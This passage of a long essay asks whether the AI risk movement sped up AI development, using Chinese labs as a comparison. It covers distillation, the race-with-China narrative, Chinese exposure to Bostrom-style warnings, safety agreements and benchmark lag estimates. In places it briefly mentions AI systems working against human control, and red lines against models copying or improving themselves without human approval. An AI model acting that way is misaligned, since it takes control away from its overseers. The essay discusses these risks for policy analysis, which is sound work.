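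Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much distillation helps a lab that is short of computing power. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with R1's 79.8%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. Epoch estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of training, and that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. Even 100 billion tokens would be less than 1% of the text DeepSeek trained V3 on, so distillation can improve a model already trained on a huge amount of text but can't replace that first stage.

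Epoch guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a lab needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Suppose keeping up with the best models takes ten times as much computing power each year. A lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then be a year behind. If distillation cut its needs to a third, the remaining gap would be a factor of 3.3, or about six months. The growth rate in this example is invented and Epoch calls its evidence patchy, so the saving could easily be much smaller or somewhat larger.

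### From China to the United States

Llama contained at least one important Chinese invention. A transformer needs some way to represent the order of the words, and in 2021 Su Jianlin and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, proposed rotary position embedding. It treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs, and turns each pair through an angle that grows with the token's position. If the query is at position m, the key is at position n, and the angle for one step is θ, the comparison between them depends only on:

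mθ − nθ = (m − n)θ

The model can therefore detect that one word comes three places before another, wherever they are in the text. Like ResNet, the method came from China and returned there by way of America. Meta adopted it for Llama, and Alibaba and 01.AI then adopted it along with the rest of Llama's design.

By 2025 American developers were using whole Chinese models. That July, Nvidia released reasoning models it had made by training Qwen on answers from DeepSeek's R1. The Allen Institute for AI, in Seattle, used outputs from Qwen and DeepSeek models to train its Olmo 3. Bloomberg reported in December that Meta was using Qwen, along with open models from Google and OpenAI, to help train its next model. This differs from using fraudulent accounts, because the developers of Qwen and R1 had published the weights for such purposes. But the Commerce Ministry was right that distillation goes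 on in both countries.

Meinhardt and colleagues report that Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. That month, 63% of new models that developers adapted from existing ones started from a Chinese model. By these measures, Chinese labs, which had relied on Meta's open weights in 2023, had become a leading source of open weights two years later. The figures cover the whole world, and downloads don't show who is using a model or for what.

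The largest American labs publish too little for anyone to know how many Chinese methods they use, though they could certainly read about DeepSeek's. Epoch AI argues that copying does little to help labs with less computing power catch up, because labs with more can copy from them in turn, especially from open models. Chinese competition may also have affected American release dates. A week after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman called the new competitor invigorating and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

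### The race in American politics

American companies and politicians have cited Chinese progress as a reason to build AI faster. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and two co-authors trace this argument through American policy in their 2026 paper *When the chips are down*, which Transformer's article draws on. They date the fear of losing an AI race to China from 2017, when the State Council published its AI plan. That year, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

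*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes an earlier paper in which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". AI+, China's main policy for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 refers to it only cautiously. The government has not pooled the country's computing power for a single large project, which a state race to AGI would require. But DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want AGI, so Americans did not invent the competition between companies.

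People with ties to the AI risk movement helped spread the idea of a race with China. The publication Transformer names the research organisation RAND, which Open Philanthropy has funded, and Dario Amodei, who has called for a group of democracies to scale up quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* called it "essential" that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. The military contractors Palantir and Scale AI, which wanted government contracts, also spread the idea, as did Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which wanted less regulation.

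Fear of falling behind China in AI supported the chip controls under President Biden and fewer rules for American companies under President Trump. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race led politicians to give up regulation at home. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead, and the governor vetoed it.

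It is hard to say how much sooner any model arrived because of the idea of a race, and nobody has produced a serious estimate. American companies were already investing enormous sums for commercial reasons, and before 2025 the United States had few rules that could have delayed a training run. The idea probably sped up American AI less than ChatGPT's success did. It could still affect China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if enough people believe it is.

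### Which channels depended on the risk-linked labs

If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed, Chinese labs could still have bought Nvidia chips, perhaps with fewer restrictions. They could still have learned about the transformer from Google's papers and used Meta's programming tools, and Yang Zhilin could still have gone to Carnegie Mellon. These channels would have been enough to build large language models.

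Llama is a less certain case. Meta had its own reasons to share its work, since outside developers improve what it publishes and it doesn't depend on selling access to models. But its first very large language model was an attempt to reproduce GPT-3, and Llama used what OpenAI and DeepMind had learned. Without those two labs, Meta would probably have published something similar after Google had shown that very large models were useful. Alibaba and 01.AI would then have had their template later, perhaps by the same one to three years that GPT-3's successors at Google would have been delayed.

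Without OpenAI and Anthropic, Chinese labs would have lacked the example of ChatGPT, at least until another company released a good chatbot to the public. They also could not have distilled GPT or Claude. They could eventually have distilled Google's models instead, but xAI might not have existed, because Elon Musk founded it after falling out with OpenAI.

ChatGPT's example probably saved China more time than distillation has. It affected whether Alibaba, Baidu and Liang would commit money and people to chatbots, and four of the six best-known startups were founded after its release. Distillation became important only once these companies already had strong models, and Epoch's estimate suggests it saved them months rather than years.

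## How far AI risk ideas reached Chinese AI, 2014 to 2026

Warnings about AI reached China along with papers, code and chips. If they helped persuade anyone there to build advanced AI, China is an even worse control. But contact with the AI risk movement counts as exposure only if somebody acted on it. The clearest signs would be someone founding or funding a company or laboratory, or changing its research, because of that contact.

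### The warnings of 2015

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in English in 2014 and in Chinese early the next year. Bostrom argues that a machine much more intelligent than people would probably harm them in pursuing its goals, unless its makers had first worked out how to control it. Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006) is also available in Chinese on his institute's website, though the translation is undated.

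A popular essay by the American blogger Tim Urban probably reached far more people. Published in January 2015, it was about superintelligence and drew heavily on Bostrom. A Chinese translation followed in February and spread widely on the messaging service WeChat, according to Wang's column *奇点理论* (2015). Wang, a doctoral student in AI at Carnegie Mellon, told worried readers that there was no need for concern. He wrote that speech recognisers still misheard children, old people and anyone with a strong accent, and that many researchers doubted that computers understood language at all. He criticised the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that people will merge with machines in 2045, but didn't address Bostrom's argument.

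Robin Li of Baidu heard the argument about AI risk from Bill Gates and Elon Musk on 29 March 2015, when he interviewed them at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, quotes Musk comparing AI to nuclear energy, which is easy to release and hard to contain. Musk wanted "vastly more effort" to go into safety than into advancing AI.

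Gates agreed and recommended Bostrom's book. In 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015), he argued that evolution has given people a general learning algorithm, but it runs on a slow computer with little memory, and every new person has to start from nothing. A machine with an equally good algorithm would have none of these handicaps, so he expected it to pass the human level almost as soon as it reached it. In *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, Tegmark (2015) was pleased to report that Gates had also praised a new safety research programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in the AI risk movement.

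Chinese press coverage was less clear. Liu (2015), in *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA*, reported Musk's advice not to rush. But China Daily (2015) turned Gates's argument into a remark by Musk about "mathematical models of the evolution of man through computers", which few readers could have understood.

Li had proposed his state-backed "China Brain" project earlier that month, so the conversation can't have given him the idea. According to *Bill Gates tells China to learn from Japan's mistakes* (Wan, 2015), Gates welcomed Chinese spending on basic research but advised against copying Japan, which in the 1980s had committed its national computing project to very specific goals and methods. Gates therefore both warned Li about superintelligence and advised him on running a state AI programme at that breakfast. Baidu published Deep Speech 2 that December, and its later research shows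 no sign that Li acted on the warning.

Andrew Ng, Baidu's chief scientist, knew the warnings well but rejected them and worried more about jobs. He told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng complained that policymakers were already misallocating resources "to address a phantom".

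Ng's reason was technical. Translation programs had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated worse than people did, so he concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. This is also a reason not to try to build AGI. The movement's writers said that AGI was both dangerous and possible, and Ng rejected both claims while at Baidu. Critics of the movement suspect that the claim that AGI was possible did more to motivate founders than the warning did.

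### Scientists who expected superintelligence

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, thought superintelligence was possible and mostly welcomed it. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises his 2015 article about a "superbrain". Huang saw no fundamental obstacle to copying the human brain in hardware or simulation, and expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. He thought machines could work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He hoped a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity would merge with it, though he admitted it might be a devil rather than an angel.

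Huang's views matter because he later led BAAI, the state-backed Beijing laboratory that aimed at AGI before DeepSeek did. If the movement's ideas helped found any important Chinese laboratory, it was most likely BAAI. But Huang's article was about copying the brain, while BAAI's large language models followed GPT-3. The government set up BAAI a year after the national AI plan, which was reason enough to found it. The British mathematician I. J. Good had also described self-improving machines in 1965, before the movement began.

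Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who did much to popularise the term AGI, was a more direct link. He had been director of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, although he was much more optimistic than Yudkowsky. In March 2016, nine days after AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol, he joined a televised debate at Boao. The panel included the heads of the search company Sogou and the speech recognition company iFlytek. Boao Forum for Asia's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2016) records that four of the six panellists expected AI to defeat human intelligence before 2045.

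Goertzel returned the next year for a panel with Zhang Yaqin, then Baidu's president. The forum's summary, *人工智能：对话科学家* (2017), lists as a main point that AI replaced humans only in science-fiction films. Chinese executives had clearly encountered the idea of superhuman AI by then and disagreed about it, but a panel discussion is poor evidence of how they spent their companies' money.

Over the next few years the warnings became familiar enough for prominent people to respond to them. Sina Finance (2017) printed a speech in which Stephen Hawking warned that AI might redesign itself and replace humans. That summer *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017), an article in a Chinese science magazine, reported Kai-Fu Lee's view that the real threats were economic imbalance and a shift in global power. Peking University's *Hao Ping* (2019) reported that in May 2019 Hao Ping, the university's president, said people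 need not be as pessimistic as Hawking.

Some influential people in China took the danger seriously. The newsletter ChinAI called the philosopher Zhao Tingyang "the Bostrom of China" for an essay that treats superintelligence as an existential risk. Tan Tieniu's 2018 briefing for Chinese legislators, in DigiChina's translation, described a "devil camp" of people who thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. It also summarised a report on malicious uses of AI that researchers at Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and 11 other institutions had published that February. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, led the report, so the movement's research reached China's legislature within months. But the briefing came a year after the national AI plan, and it went on to stress AI's strategic importance.

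In May 2019 BAAI published the Beijing AI Principles with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry group that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Most of the 15 principles cover topics such as privacy, fairness and education, but one is to continue research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and another is to cooperate to avoid a "malicious AI race". Few corporate or government principles anywhere mentioned superintelligence in 2019, so at least one drafter had probably read the literature on AI risk. The principles were not binding, and BAAI began training very large models soon afterwards.

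The contact with AI risk ideas that comes closest to exposure is a 2021 paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. In it, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trace the danger to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that people can't control. They recommend judging a system by its capabilities, motives and behaviour. One of their defences is "motivation selection", Bostrom's term for controlling a machine by shaping its goals. They warn that if an AGI improved itself until it far surpassed people, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without enough countermeasures (translated by Sheehan (2024) in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*).

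Two of the paper's seven authors were Huang and Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Lab. In 2018 Gao had led the first study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. Both men were helping to build very large models. The paper was submitted on 7 April 2021, 19 days before Peng Cheng Lab and Huawei released PanGu-α. The journal published it on 1 June, the day BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0.

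By 2021, the heads of two of China's leading state-backed laboratories had encountered the movement's central argument and agreed with much of it. This does not seem to have affected what their laboratories built. PanGu's developers were following GPT-3's example. According to Logogram, the paper did not lead to much safety research at BAAI either, and some of its proposals are confused. For example, the paper suggests instilling human values through evolutionary algorithms, then says in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult and that only a full copy of a human brain would work.

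The teams that trained the models wrote about more immediate dangers. Ding and Xiao found that nearly half the projects in their survey discussed ethics or governance, which corrected a common Western belief that Chinese developers ignored the subject. Inspur's researchers showed that their model Yuan 1.0, when prompted with patriarchal opinions, generated the claim that fertility was the basis of women's social status. Alibaba's M6 team worried about fake news and recommended restricting access to some models. Inspur and BAAI asked people who wanted to use certain models to say who they were and what they planned to do.

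Bias and misuse differ from the catastrophe that Bostrom describes, in which the system itself works against human control and there may be no second chance to correct it. A biased model does damage in ordinary use, but its developers can measure the bias and correct it in the next version. A person who misuses a model to write fake news still controls the model. Misuse could also be catastrophic if a model helped somebody make a biological weapon, but the Chinese developers did not discuss that kind of misuse. A company can write carefully about bias without any exposure to the AI risk movement.

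### Safety work after ChatGPT

Concern about AI catastrophe became much more common in China after ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. He also helped with *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), a Chinese survey on the subject. In June BAAI held a full-day forum on the safety of the most advanced AI. Huang later argued for building stronger protections against powerful AI rather than making AI less powerful.

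The most influential convert was Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Sheehan writes that Yao began mentioning AI safety in talks around 2020 and became more urgent in 2023. That October he joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others in a paper that warned of human extinction and asked large companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another author was Xue Lan, who chaired a committee that advised the science ministry on AI. Zhang Yaqin, by then at Tsinghua, was a senior adviser to an international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio led.

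The main agreements and institutions followed over the next two years.

| Date | Agreement or institution | Chinese participants | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | First International Dialogue on AI Safety, Britain | Yao and three other computer scientists | Joint statement on reducing extreme risks |
| March 2024 | Second International Dialogue, Beijing | Yao, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and others | Red lines, such as AI that copies or improves itself without human approval |
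| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Zhipu AI | Safeguards, and limits on the risk a company will accept |
| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance | 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent | Safety teams, testing, transparency and safety research |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others | A counterpart to the British and American safety institutes |
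| July 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Warning levels and red lines for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control |

Several of these have ties to the movement. Brian Tse, who founded the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, had been an affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute. Concordia has published regular reports on AI safety in China since October 2023. FAR AI, an American research group that Open Philanthropy has funded, helped organise the International Dialogues. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng describe Chinese safety work as more advanced than outsiders generally realise. They have an interest in saying so, but the growing number of Chinese signatures supports their claim.

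The effect of the signatures is harder to establish. DeepSeek made its commitments two days before it released V3 and less than a month before R1, so the commitments can hardly have slowed either model. Liang Wenfeng still said nothing about the dangers of AGI in the leaked 2026 investor minutes. Sheehan found in 2024 that most Chinese safety research came from universities and that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, published relatively little.

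Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, is the strongest case of exposure to AI risk ideas in China. Its director, Zhou Bowen, says that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law" because plotting one against the other would give a 45-degree line. According to Logogram, the laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. This is a real change in its research, but it came after the release of ChatGPT.

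The Chinese government's views are hard to read, partly because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. When officials ask for AI to be *anquan*, they may mean that it should resist hackers, avoid forbidden political topics or stay under human control. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a passage that also covered natural disasters and biological hazards. Sheehan concludes that they meant large-scale threats to public safety rather than censorship, because the document deals with AI-generated content in a separate section. But Chinese policy advisers also often say that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that policy swings between control and growth according to how strong Chinese leaders think their AI and their economy are.

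By September 2026 the movement's proposals had become part of the dispute over chips. Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down and Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China. China's commerce ministry responded angrily (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate about AI risk as "fear-mongering" (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). Experts told the state newspaper Global Times that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

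Outside the ministries, people were less hostile. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found scepticism rather than rejection among Chinese technologists and policy experts, much as in the United States. At Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 event, Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, agreed that uncontrolled AI threatens humanity, according to the transcript in Pekingnology. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, notes that several experts had long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that its government and laboratories did not take AGI very seriously. Tse told Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that Chinese researchers think less about when AGI will arrive than American researchers do.

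### Ideas without the movement's money or people

The AI risk movement gave the labs linked to it investors and recruits as well as ideas. It is not known to have funded any of the leading Chinese developers, which got their money from advertising, online shopping, share trading, venture capital and the state, and hired mainly from universities and other technology companies. In China, the movement's money and personal networks are visible mostly in organisations that work on safety, such as Concordia AI and the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

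The dates also make it unlikely that safety work started the Chinese race, because the developers came first. Baidu adopted deep learning in 2012, three years before Li's conversation with Gates and Musk. Zhipu was founded in 2019, and its chief executive signed his first safety statement in 2024. Students of Yao founded Megvii about nine years before he began to talk about AI safety.

Safety research can still improve capabilities, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Shanghai AI Laboratory's SafeWork-R1, which the lab presents as safe by design, learns to reason in much the same way as other advanced models, according to Logogram. Such work might give Chinese developers useful techniques, but SafeWork-R1 came out after DeepSeek's R1, so it can't explain why Chinese companies started building reasoning models.

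Chinese AI therefore passes the exposure test fairly well until about 2021 and less well afterwards, when important scientists accepted the warnings and some laboratories changed their research. In the equation for the lag, China's direct gain from the movement's ideas was probably close to zero throughout, while its gain through OpenAI's products and papers was much larger.

Evidence from before 2020 could overturn this judgement, such as a funding proposal, letter or interview in which a Chinese founder or official cited Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's arguments as a reason to build AGI, or a record that the movement had funded a developer or supplied its first researchers. BAAI's founding papers from 2018 would be the best place to look, because Huang had been thinking about superintelligence for years and the academy wanted AGI before ChatGPT made the goal fashionable.

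## What the gap between the countries measures, 2023 to 2026

Estimates of how far Chinese language models have trailed American ones since 2023 range from a few weeks to 14 months. This lag doesn't measure how much time the AI risk movement saved, even though the leading American labs had the movement's help and the Chinese ones did not. The movement could have sped up deep learning by a very large amount and still left only a short lag, and a long lag could be entirely due to other causes.

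### How the measures work

The best models soon get nearly full marks on any fixed test, so a single test can't track the lag for long. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, its Capabilities Index, using a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty together, so a good score on a hard test counts for more, and Epoch can compare models scored on different tests.

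Epoch converts scores into a time lag by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and the lag averaged 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14. The longest gap followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

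The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), it models the chance p that a model solves a task as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty, so a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI rescales ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the best American model tested, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 was roughly as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

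On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. CAISI found a longer lag mostly because it used different tests. V4 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on three sets of competition mathematics problems, but on a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, so it can't have picked them based on V4's scores. But it gave cyberattack skills, where V4 was weak, a fifth of the total weight, so a different weighting would have produced a different lag.

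Private tests generally show a longer lag, probably because developers can tune a model to do well on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight and closed models on 17 tests. The open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones.

Most leading Chinese models have been open and most leading American ones closed, so people often use the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between the countries. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best open models were four months behind on average. Epoch had changed its rule since the earlier average of seven months, so the lower figure doesn't mean China had gained three months. The new rule counted an open model as having caught up if random resampling of the test results put it ahead at least 5% of the time. When Epoch required the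 open model's actual score to be higher, the gap was six months.

Stanford University's AI Index gives a gap of 2.7%, which is harder to interpret. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 on a public leaderboard, 2.7% above the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0. The ratings come from people choosing between two models' answers. As in chess, only the differences between ratings matter, and a lead of 40 points means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged but cut the percentage gap to 1.6%, so the percentage means very little. By the same measure the gap was only 0.4% in February 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, so China had fallen further behind by the time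 people were quoting 2.7% as near-parity.

### Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max

In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who expected it to narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), found that the size of the gap depended on the index. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary calculation of its score on Epoch's index.

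Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight to short programming problems and agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. K3 was very good at these, but on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it was still behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

K3 was also much weaker at attacking computer systems. A week after the announcement, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model on Epoch's index of these skills was Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

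Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model, released in October, did about as well in simulated attacks on computer networks as a model Anthropic had released in June. That is a lag of about four months, the short end of the institute's July estimate of four to seven months for open models.

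Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, tracked the lag up to 3 December 2026 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which he used because it puts old and new models on one scale. For each open model, he counted the days between the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as well and the publication of the open model's weights. R1 was 130 days behind, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. By 3 December nobody had published a better open model than K3.1 Pro, so the current lag had grown to 93 days. The estimates also differ because Epoch averages over every day, including days on which Chinese labs release nothing, so its figure is longer than the lag on release days.

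Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and, unlike earlier Qwen flagships, closed weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that it beat both K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, then about two and a half months old, on programming tests. These are the developer's own results in one subject, the kind of evidence that made V4 look only two months behind. Raschka's review covers only open models, so it omits Qwen4-Max. If more Chinese companies keep their best models' weights closed, the gap between open and closed models will become a worse guide to the gap between the countries.

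| Models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Best open models, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | 8 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
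| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

Some people expected the gap to close. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended a trend line on the Intelligence Index and projected a gap of zero on 3 December, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Dborin had also pointed out that the average gap across 18 tests was steady at just under five months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar gap of 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length doubles every 5.5 months for the best closed models, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as the trailing models can.

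In late 2026, Chinese models were roughly two to eight months behind. The gap was smaller in programming than in difficult mathematics or in skills that private tests measure.

### Models that American labs hold back

All these measures use release dates, but a lab may have a model long before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. If the Chinese model that surpassed it in May 2024 came out soon after training, the real lag was closer to 21 months than to the 14 months between the releases.

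A more recent example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had it from 24 February 2026, and in April the company launched it only as part of a project called Glasswing. In June it publicly released Fable 5, which scored almost the same on Epoch's index. Measures that count only public models therefore date this level of ability three and a half months after Anthropic reached it. Chinese labs may hold models back too, but scaling01 thinks American labs do more thorough safety testing, which could add about a month to the true lag.

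Some of that caution probably comes from the AI risk movement. If so, the movement has shortened the measured lag by delaying American releases, even if it also caused the models to be developed sooner.

### Why the lag is not the acceleration

The earlier equation for the lag becomes easier to use with three letters. Let a be the acceleration in the United States, s the share of it that reached China, and b the lag China would have had without the movement. The observed lag G is then:

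G = b + a(1 − s)

Solving for the acceleration gives:

a = (G − b) / (1 − s)

With Epoch's average of seven months for G, different assumptions give very different answers.

| Lag without the movement (b) | Share passed on to China (s) | Acceleration (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 | 7 months |
| 6 months | 0.9 | 10 months |
| 1 month | 0.9 | 60 months |
| 7 months | 1 | any number of months |

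People who use the lag as a measure of the acceleration assume, as in the top row, that China would have kept level with the United States and that it learned nothing from the American labs. Almost everything in the Chinese record contradicts the second assumption.

Suppose Chinese labs always need seven months to copy an American model. They would have matched a model OpenAI released in March 2023 in October 2023. If OpenAI had released the same model two years later, they would have matched it in October 2025. The lag is seven months either way, so it measures how long copying takes and doesn't show when the original appeared.

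Most Chinese developers of large language models started after GPT-3 or ChatGPT came out and followed their example, so s is probably close to 1. It may be somewhat lower because of the chip controls, which people linked to the movement helped to bring about. Suppose the movement brought American AI forward by 24 months, China gained 22 months by following, and the controls set it back three months. China's net gain would be 19 months, s would be 19/24, or 0.79, and the lag would be five months longer than it would have been without the movement.

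When s is high, small errors in the lag become large errors in the acceleration. At s = 0.9, each month of error in G or b changes the result by ten months. Estimates of G for 2026 range from about two to eight months, so if b is one month, the acceleration could be anywhere from 10 to 70 months. Better tests would not help much, because nobody can measure b or s.

Under the formula, the lag also shrinks when a larger share of American progress reaches China, even if the movement's effect on the pace of progress is unchanged. Open weights and distillation may have raised that share, which limits what we can infer from a shrinking lag.

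### Guesses about a world without the movement

Others have tried to estimate the acceleration by imagining an alternative history. David Manheim gives the most detailed dates, in an essay about a world where Yudkowsky never talked to Hassabis or Altman. In that world, AlexNet still happens, but companies are years slower to buy chips for AI. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs do most of the research. In 2021, cloud companies quietly start selling text generators somewhat better than GPT-2. Models reach GPT-3.5's training compute in 2025 and GPT-4's size in 2026, about three years later than they really did.

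Progress in the imagined world then speeds up, because its companies can train on much cheaper and faster chips than those of 2023. By 2028 it has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress. In this story the acceleration shrinks from about three years for a model like GPT-4 to perhaps one year for much stronger systems. Manheim says that the story is not evidence.

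One commenter guessed that without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, AI would have been only six to 12 months behind by 2025. The commenter argued that science fiction, the Turing test, IBM's chess computer and Kurzweil's forecasts had already made thinking machines a familiar idea, and that Yudkowsky's introductions between founders and funders sped up deals that other people would have made a little later. The reply was that this treats technology as predetermined. If Microsoft and Facebook had led the field, pursuing their own goals, they might not have concentrated on language models at all, and societies have neglected other promising technologies, such as solar power, for decades.

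The Chinese record partly supports the reply, since Baidu and High-Flyer both had the means to train a giant language model but waited until OpenAI had shown what one could do. However, by January 2020 Google's chatbot Meena had already used a third as much training compute as GPT-3 would, so 2025 seems very late for reaching the level of GPT-3.5.

In a LessWrong discussion in 2023, the guesses differed even more. One participant, who was angry about the movement's role, put the speed-up at around five years. Another had thought that people believed it was ten to 40 years. A third gave only a 3% chance to more than a decade, because computing would keep getting cheaper until somebody tried. If its price halves every two and a half years, GPT-3's final training run, which Cottier puts at about $12 million, would cost $750,000 after ten years, and many more companies could afford to take the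 risk.

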